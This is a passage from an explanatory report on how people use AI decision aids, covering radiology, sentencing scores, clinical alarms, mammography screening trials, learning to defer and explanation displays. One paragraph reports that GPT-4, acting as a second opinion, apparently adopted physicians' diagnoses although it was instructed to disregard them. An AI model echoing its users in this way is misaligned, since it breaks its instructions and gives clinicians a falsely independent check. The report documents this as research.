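The average hides two opposite effects. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its predictions were uncertain. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should not, on average, do worse for having more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they did so with a formula:

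log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who weighed everything correctly would give both their own judgement and the AI's evidence a weight of 1. In the best-fitting version of the formula, the radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26.

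Giving the AI too little weight would have wasted some of its value but would not have done harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way toward the right answer still ends up closer to it. The harm arose because radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. This is a form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

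Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20 per cent, while the AI estimates 30 per cent. Compared with the usual 10 per cent, the AI's estimate looks like strong evidence, since it raises the odds nearly fourfold. If the radiologist multiplied their own odds by the same amount, they would arrive at 49 per cent.

But the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow. If the AI usually gives about 40 per cent for X-rays with a shadow like this, an estimate of 30 per cent is mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should lower their own estimate below 20 per cent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would instead raise it to about 30 per cent. Underweighting the AI makes the mistake smaller, but the radiologist's estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

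Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how this mistake would affect them. Error is the difference between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which counts as either 0 or 100 per cent.

| If the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Actual effect of seeing the AI on average error |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate moves the right way and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
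| The estimate moves the right way but perhaps too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| The estimate moves the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out, so the AI made no difference on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

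The experiment used the specialists' opinion as the right answer, not a confirmed diagnosis, but the results were similar when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways. The AI was a 2019 model, and a better one would probably be uncertain less often. Users could still make the independence mistake with any tool that analyses the same evidence they do. Warning them that the AI analysed the same evidence might help, but the experiment did not test this.

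### Judges with other aims

A person may believe a tool's prediction and still have a reason not to act on it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the effects of giving Virginia judges computed risk scores for people they were sentencing for serious crimes. The scores changed the judges' decisions but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

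In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that the judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may therefore agree entirely with the prediction. The judge would still have to decide how much weight to give to blame even with a much more accurate score, such as the bail program described earlier might provide.

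Not every such departure should count as under-reliance. Before trying to increase adherence, an organisation should find out whether its staff doubt the prediction or are pursuing a goal that the tool leaves out, because more training on the tool's accuracy can help only if they doubt the prediction.

### Alarms that are usually false

False alarms interrupt people's work and take up their time and attention. People who receive many of them may start to ignore all alarms, including real ones, which is known as alert fatigue. A setting that detects more cases but also raises more false alarms can therefore lead staff to help fewer patients.

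Suppose a hospital monitors 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a dangerous illness, and can choose between two alarm settings. The shares of alarms that staff act on are assumptions.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| True alarms | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 38% |
| Share of alarms staff act on | 50% | 90% |
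| Ill patients caught | 40 | 54 |

Setting A detects 20 more ill patients than setting B, but staff catch 14 fewer. They also follow up about 13 alarms for each patient they catch, compared with fewer than three under setting B. If each follow-up takes five minutes, they spend 67 minutes per patient caught under setting A and 13 under setting B.

Setting B catches more patients than A only if staff act on fewer than about 68 per cent of A's alarms. The example assumes that staff ignore alarms at random. If they instead dismissed half of A's alarms but acted on 72 of the 80 true ones, A would be clearly better. A hospital therefore needs to know which alarms its staff ignore as well as how many.

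The figures for setting B are also optimistic if the hospital reaches B only by raising the threshold on A's tool. In the standard signal detection model, a tool with A's sensitivity and specificity would detect only 42 of the 100 ill patients at a specificity of 99 per cent. Staff who acted on 90 per cent of the alarms would catch about 38 ill patients, slightly fewer than under setting A, though with less than a quarter of the work. To get all of B's benefit, the hospital would probably need a better tool or one whose scores for ill patients vary more widely than the model assumes.

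### Overrides and warnings in hospitals

Clinicians override many alerts, but often with good reason. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts about prescriptions and found that clinicians had overridden 53 per cent. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate. The appropriate share ranged from 92 per cent for alerts about patients' allergies to 12 per cent for alerts about drugs and kidney function.

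Clinicians were mostly right to dismiss the allergy alerts, so those alerts needed to be more selective. They were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, which was a more serious problem. A manager who saw only the overall override rate could easily miss this difference.

The number of alerts also affects how people respond. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit reduced the likelihood that the clinician would accept a reminder by 30 per cent. Clinicians also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so some of the difference may have come from more complicated patients, who trigger more reminders and leave less time to deal with each.

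Changing the alarm threshold cannot fix a tool that barely separates ill patients from the rest. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they examined, it flagged 18 per cent of stays but detected only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. Combined with its specificity of 83 per cent, that detection rate gives a d-prime, a measure of how well the system separates the two groups, of only about 0.5. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alarms but missed even more cases.

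A more recent trial shows that a warning system can do much better. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) tested software that estimates a patient's risk from patterns in nurses' records, such as how often they check on the patient. Nurses tend to check more often when they are worried, so the software can alert doctors to concerns they might not otherwise hear about.

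The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue as usual, and followed more than 60,000 hospital stays. The risk of death was about 36 per cent lower in the units with the system. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25 per cent more common, perhaps because staff recognised more patients who needed them. These figures measure the combined effect of the system and how staff responded to it, which sensitivity and specificity alone do not measure.

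## Arranging who judges first and who sees which cases

An organisation can change how people use a tool without changing the tool itself. It can decide whether staff see the advice before or after they form an opinion, and which cases they see at all. In a hospital that uses software to read chest X-rays, the main options are:

- **Advice from the start:** the doctor opens the X-ray and sees the software's findings beside it.
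- **Person first:** the doctor records an answer, sees the software's findings and then confirms or changes the answer.
- **Second reader:** the software checks every X-ray separately and raises an alert if the doctor seems to have missed something. In clinics where two doctors read each image, it can replace one of them.
- **Sorting:** the software looks at every X-ray first and determines how much human attention each one gets, which may be none.
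- **Handover:** the software decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a doctor.
- **Divided subtasks:** the software does one part of the work, such as measuring the heart, and the doctor does another, such as making the diagnosis.

### Advice first or judgement first

The experiments suggest that asking people for their own answer before they see the tool's advice protects them from anchoring on it, but also makes them ignore good advice.

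In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI's findings immediately, while the other eight had to record their own first. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including only about 5 per cent of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were right 96 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 62 per cent when it was wrong. For those who judged first, the figures were 94 and 66 per cent. At these rates, judging first would produce more right answers only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, but it was wrong on about 6 per cent of all findings. The differences are small and could be due to chance. The order also made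 little difference for findings critical to the animal's health.

Radiologists in both groups took about 190 seconds per image, but those who judged first liked the arrangement less. They called the AI useful on 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, and were more likely to feel that it slowed them down. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reconsidering a finished judgement takes extra mental effort, which would also explain why so few answers changed.

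Requiring a first answer is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

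| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Advice immediately | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but it hardly changed the overall share. The figures imply that participants' accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The three versions of forced thinking did about equally well.

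Participants rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of five compared with 2.64. When the advice was wrong, they tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can reduce performance.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised their share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2 to 11 per cent. Among other participants, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at just finding the right ingredient.

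### When the AI sees the person's answer

Who judges first can affect a language model's judgement as well as the person's. In the Stanford-led study *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. The AI gave the first opinion for 27 physicians. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, then kept or revised their answers.

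| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference.

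The AI's second opinions were often not independent. In 29 sampled cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48 per cent. In 29 matching cases where the AI answered first, this happened in only 3 per cent. The AI had apparently adopted the physicians' ideas, although it was instructed to disregard them. A hospital can prevent this by running the AI on the case without the physician's diagnoses and hiding its answer until the physician has finished.

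Physicians in the second-opinion group changed their minds far more readily than the veterinary radiologists had. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One likely reason is that the system showed where the two opinions differed and the physicians had to decide whether to revise their answers. But the 75 per cent score without AI comes from the same group's first answers, and physicians who know they will get a second attempt may try less hard on the first.

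The trial used the same cases as the earlier one in which access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the improvement, but their participants were also more familiar with AI. Eight per cent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

Recording a first answer therefore makes most sense when a tool's errors are frequent or very harmful, when staff need to keep practising, or when an organisation wants to measure reliance. With a more accurate tool, it may waste good advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people see the AI's advice immediately but must explain in writing or consult a colleague if they reject high-confidence advice on a critical finding.

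### The tool as a second reader

A second reader does not interrupt people whose answers match its own. But if it raises an alert only when the person has found nothing, it can change their answer only from "no" to "yes". It will then catch more cases and add false alarms, unless people are good at dismissing the wrong alerts.

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested something close to this with 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be fatal and hard to see on an X-ray. The physicians judged 20 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a collapsed lung. After judging each one, they saw the same image with the AI's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan. On the five subtle cases, the share of collapsed lungs they caught rose from 54.8 to 85.0 per cent.

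That increase overstates what the AI contributed. The researchers counted a case as caught if the physician had recognised it initially or ordered a CT after seeing the marks, so the figure could not fall. It rose by 349 responses, but 138 of these came from physicians who had been unsure and already wanted a CT. The other 211 came from physicians who saw no collapsed lung at first and then changed their minds, an improvement of about 18 percentage points instead of 30.

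The AI was also never wrong, because the researchers included only X-rays it had read correctly. The study therefore shows that physicians will act on good alerts, but not whether they would dismiss bad ones. The physicians gave inconsistent answers about 30 per cent of the time, partly because the questionnaire had no clear option for "the AI made me order a CT". The share of responses in favour of a CT rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent overall, but only from 11.5 to 16.7 per cent when the inconsistent answers were excluded.

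In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and discuss the doubtful ones. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, so their judgements were independent of it. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found about 2 per cent fewer. Both differences could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that replacing one radiologist with the AI would cause many more cancers to be missed.

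A much larger British trial will test the same replacement in 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the technology will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Sorting cases in the Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for any of these workflows comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish national screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) lists four sites in south-west Sweden, including Malmö and Lund. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists.

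In the AI group, each examination went through these steps:

1. The AI gave the mammogram a risk score.
2. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two.
3. The radiologists saw the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas, and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

About 90 per cent of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A person still looked at every mammogram, so the AI could reduce the attention a cancer received but could not dismiss one on its own.

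| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with almost the same number of false positives. DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* reports that they also did 48,444 fewer readings, cutting their workload by 44 per cent.

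Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These include many of the dangerous cancers that a better screening method should catch.

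In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. They had decided in advance that they needed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they did. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48), but these numbers are small.

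The higher sensitivity does not show whether the extra cancers mattered, because finding a harmless tumour at screening also raises sensitivity. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may still help. Others may never have needed treatment. Results from later screening rounds could help show how many belong to each group.

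Earlier laboratory studies of marks on mammograms did not settle whether the gains outweigh the harm from unmarked cancers. In this trial the gains seem to have outweighed the harm, even though only one radiologist read most examinations. But the trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. A clinic that adopts only the sorting cannot count on the same results.

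Sorting can also identify people who need more attention. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI picked out high-risk women from those whose mammograms had looked normal. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among high-risk women who had an MRI as among those who did not.

### Why the German study is weaker evidence

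*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme, about four times the size of MASAI. The AI both sorted examinations and acted as a second reader. It tagged 57 per cent of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist and showed no result for the others until a radiologist had read them. If the radiologist then found nothing in an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look again.

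The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those cases turned out to be cancer. They dismissed the rest, about half, which suggests they did not follow the AI blindly, although some of the dismissed alerts may have been right.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women had to return for tests. There are several reasons to trust this comparison less than the Swedish one:

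- **No random assignment:** radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore received more of the easy cases.
- **Dependence on adjustment:** the researchers discovered this habit during the study and had to change their planned analysis. Without adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the statistical model. The model corrected for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the examination, but it could not correct for anything else that influenced their choice.
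- **No interval cancers yet:** more than half of the extra cancers were at a very early stage that may never become invasive.
- **Commercial interest:** some of the authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

Radiologists tended to use the AI viewer for easy cases, which by itself would have made the AI look worse, so the adjustment moves the result in a plausible direction. The study also shows how radiologists behave when nobody controls their workflow.

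PRAIM also provides a rough estimate of what people add by reading examinations an AI considers normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 of these examinations, or about one in 7,700. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, a radiologist would read for about 84 hours to find each cancer. People are also most likely to miss targets this rare. A programme with too few radiologists might reasonably spend those hours elsewhere, but nobody would then catch the AI's mistakes on these women, and the programme would need another way to find them.

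### Handing over the cases the expert handles better

Online platforms often let software remove obviously unacceptable posts and send the rest to human moderators. In such arrangements, the software usually passes on any case where its confidence is below a set threshold, such as 80 per cent, regardless of whether a person would judge that case any better.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method that takes the expert's ability into account. It trains a program to make two decisions together: what answer to give, and whether to answer at all. The aim is to minimise

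system error = chance that the tool keeps a case and gets it wrong + chance that it hands a case over and the expert gets it wrong.

The best rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the tool to be right about it. In this invented example, a tool and an expert could each judge 1,000 cases:

| Type of case | Number | Tool right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 98% | 92% |
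| Unusual | 200 | 75% | 90% |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 65% | 55% |

The tool alone gets 868 cases right and the expert alone gets 842. An 80 per cent threshold sends both the unusual and the ambiguous cases to the expert, and together the tool and the expert get 878 right. The best rule sends the expert only the unusual cases, which raises the total to 898.

To learn such a rule, the program needs past cases with the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more option beside the possible answers. The program gives each option a probability, p, and training adjusts these probabilities to reduce

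loss = −log p(correct answer) − e × log p(hand over),

where e is 1 if the expert was right about the case and 0 otherwise. The program is therefore rewarded for handing over only the kinds of case that the expert tends to get right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough program, minimising this loss leads to the best rule.

Training the program's predictions and its rule for handing over cases together helps most when the program is too simple to do well on every case, because training can then sacrifice accuracy on cases the expert handles well to improve it on the others. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) explains that the organisation can also add a penalty for using the expert's time, so that the program hands over a case only when the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

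The method depends on accurate information about the expert. Suppose the training data came from a senior doctor, but the unusual cases now go to a junior doctor who gets only 70 per cent of them right. The total falls from 898 to 858, which is worse than using the tool alone. The tool would keep sending these cases to the junior doctor because its training data doesn't reflect the change of doctor.

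Dividing cases between the tool and an expert can make earlier records of the expert's accuracy misleading. An expert who used to see a mixture of cases now sees mostly difficult ones, perhaps with less time for each, and may get more of them wrong than those records suggest. Experts' skills can also decline if the tool takes over all the routine work. Many of Mozannar and Sontag's tests used simulated experts, who do not tire or change. An organisation that uses learned deferral should therefore keep sending experts a random sample of all cases and retrain the tool when the experts' results change.

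### Dividing the task itself

When a person and a tool do different parts of a task, no one has to choose between two opinions on the same question. In the pooled 2026 experiments, combinations that divided the work performed better, although the comparison was exploratory. Dawes proposed one such division, in which experts code the facts and a formula combines them.

The main risk is that an error in an early step passes unnoticed into later ones. If software extracts the facts from a file correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a person who relies on them decides correctly 90 per cent of the time, both steps go right in about 86 per cent of cases, assuming that the errors are unrelated. A person who can open the original file may catch some of the software's errors, but checking the whole file would cancel the time saved. The best place to divide the work is where the result of one step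 is easy to check before the next begins.

### Choosing a workflow

None of these studies compared all six workflows on the same task, so the table below draws partly on their results and partly on the reasoning above. The table is best used to choose which workflow to test first.

| Workflow | Cost of errors | Case volume | Relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | Moderate, or easy to correct later | High, with little time per case | Tool is better, or people can check its advice quickly |
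| Person first | Very high if people follow wrong advice | Low to moderate | Person is at least as good, or the tool is unproven |
| Second reader | Misses are much worse than false alarms | Moderate, so that people can read every case | Similar, with different errors |
| Sorting | Low for cases that get less attention | Very high, with few true cases | Tool is very reliable at recognising harmless cases |
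| Handover | Known well enough to weigh the tool's errors against the expert's | High, with too few experts for every case | Each is better at recognisable types of case |
| Divided subtasks | Tolerable at each step, or easy to catch before the next | Any | Each is clearly better at one part of the task |

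## Choosing what the tool shows

An organisation also has to decide whether to show people the tool's answer alone or add an explanation, a confidence score, a figure for the tool's overall accuracy, the underlying evidence or a warning. Any of these can raise people's scores without helping them tell good advice from bad.

Suppose a tool is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people follow 70 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. They will decide 62.5 per cent of the cases correctly. If a new display makes them follow both right and wrong answers ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises to 67.5 per cent. If the tool were right in only 40 cases, the same change would lower their accuracy from 52 to 50 per cent.

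Signal detection theory can distinguish a display that helps people tell right advice from wrong from one that only makes them follow advice more often. If following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, d-prime rises when discrimination improves, but stays roughly the same when people only loosen their criterion for accepting advice.

### Explanations that persuade

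Early studies seemed to show that explanations help people use AI, but the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people using it, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one study of deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow that AI more often would have raised their scores.

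Bansal and colleagues therefore tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

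The researchers also tried a display that showed reasons for only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for the alternative as well when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but they still had to find a better answer, and their scores did not significantly improve.

Users' opinions are a poor way to choose between such displays. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants found the AI useful when this display highlighted phrases chosen by a person, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

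### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people check an answer when the benefit is worth the effort, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. Highlighting words in a review saves little work, because the reader still has to read the review to know whether the AI is right.

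In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

- **Difficulty of the task:** the drawn route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and raised people's overall accuracy.
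- **Difficulty of the explanation:** written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than showing the answer alone.
- **Visible errors:** when the line changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw this display followed a wrong answer.
- **Reward:** people followed fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results explain why the method failed with beer reviews and worked with large mazes. However, every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible flaw, but a real model's wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. The colour change is even harder to copy, because software that can detect an illegal route should not recommend it.

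This kind of explanation works best for answers that take a long time to find but little time to check. For example, if a tool reports that a contract allows early termination, it can show the relevant clause on the original page. A lawyer can read that clause much faster than the whole contract, although another clause may change what it means.

### Agreement that proves nothing

A tool that uses several types of data can show its result for each. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together, and the assessment based on both served as the advice. Each participant saw one of four displays.

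| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d-prime | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

The share of right decisions, which the researchers call "appropriate reliance", rose by about five percentage points from the first display to the last. Most of that gain came from people more often following an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The d-primes, calculated here from the rates, are all low, and chance could easily explain the differences between them. Even with the fullest display, people scored eight points lower than they would have by always following the AI.

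When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71 to 80 per cent, but reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 38 to 25 per cent. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

People apparently mistook the agreement for confirmation. It told them nothing about accuracy because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its separate verdicts agreed or conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A designer could show separate verdicts only when they conflict, but this would help only if conflict predicts errors and people know it does.

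### Feeling that the tool is transparent

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations might lead people to accept wrong advice. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had manipulated the AI's answers to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI.

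People who found the AI more transparent switched more often from wrong answers to right ones, and also from right answers to wrong ones. The association with harmful switches combined two opposing effects:

- **Better scrutiny:** at the same levels of trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches (an effect of −0.26).
- **Trust and responsibility:** they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more harmful switches (a combined effect of +0.43).

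The net effect was +0.17, so the study links a feeling of transparency to over-reliance, but it is weaker evidence that explanations cause over-reliance. Participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not, but they rated the AI's transparency themselves, and those who already trusted it may have rated it as clearer. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.11, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

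Matschak and colleagues suggest separating explanations from anything that looks like an endorsement, telling users where explanations are known to fail, and reminding them that the final decision is theirs. They did not test these safeguards, and the reminders of responsibility described earlier have had disappointing results.

### Confidence that tracks errors

A confidence score can help with individual cases if it is higher when the tool is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity. It differs from calibration, which means, for example, that a tool reporting 80 per cent confidence is right about 80 per cent of the time.

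Suppose two tools are each right in 70 of 100 cases, and their user is right 60 per cent of the time on any kind of case. The first tool reports 70 per cent confidence every time. This score is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the user decide which answers to reject. The user does best by always following the tool, which gives 70 right answers.

The second tool reports 90 per cent confidence in 60 cases and is right in 54 of them. In the other 40 it reports 40 per cent and is right in 16. Like the first tool, it is perfectly calibrated and right in 70 of the 100 cases. The user can follow it in the first 60 cases and decide the other 40 alone, getting 24 right, for a total of 78 correct decisions.

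The eight extra right answers depend on the user doing better than the tool on the 40 cases where its confidence is low. If those cases are hard for people too, and the user gets only 40 per cent of them right, the confidence score adds no right answers.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs. The second column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent means the score does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

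| AI accuracy | Right answer has higher confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, but people gained much more from those whose confidence tracked their errors. The fifth AI was no more accurate than its users but helped them more than any of the first three. A buyer who compares tools only by accuracy could therefore choose a less useful one.

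The participants learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they had an unusually good chance to discover what the confidence scores meant. A doctor, by contrast, may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Real models also vary widely in how well their confidence tracks their errors. Developers can often correct poor calibration by adjusting the scores, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

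### Overall accuracy figures

Telling users that a tool is right 80 per cent of the time can correct their general impression of it, which may stop them from following it too often or too rarely. They may still follow it in the wrong cases, because the figure does not show which answers are wrong.

Telling people how accurate a tool is may not much change how often they follow it. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment knew that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate and still kept most of their own wrong answers.

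Separate accuracy figures for recognisable types of case are more useful than a single overall figure. A tool might be right on 92 per cent of sharp photographs and 60 per cent of blurred ones, and the user can see which kind is on the screen. The bird and hotel-review experiments showed that such information helps only if people can do better than the tool where it is weak. The figures should also come from the organisation's own cases, since accuracy on a public benchmark may be quite different.

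### Evidence without a verdict

A tool can also show relevant evidence and leave out its conclusion. TacticAI does this when it finds similar corner kicks for a coach to study. A hospital system could list a patient's abnormal test results without naming a disease.

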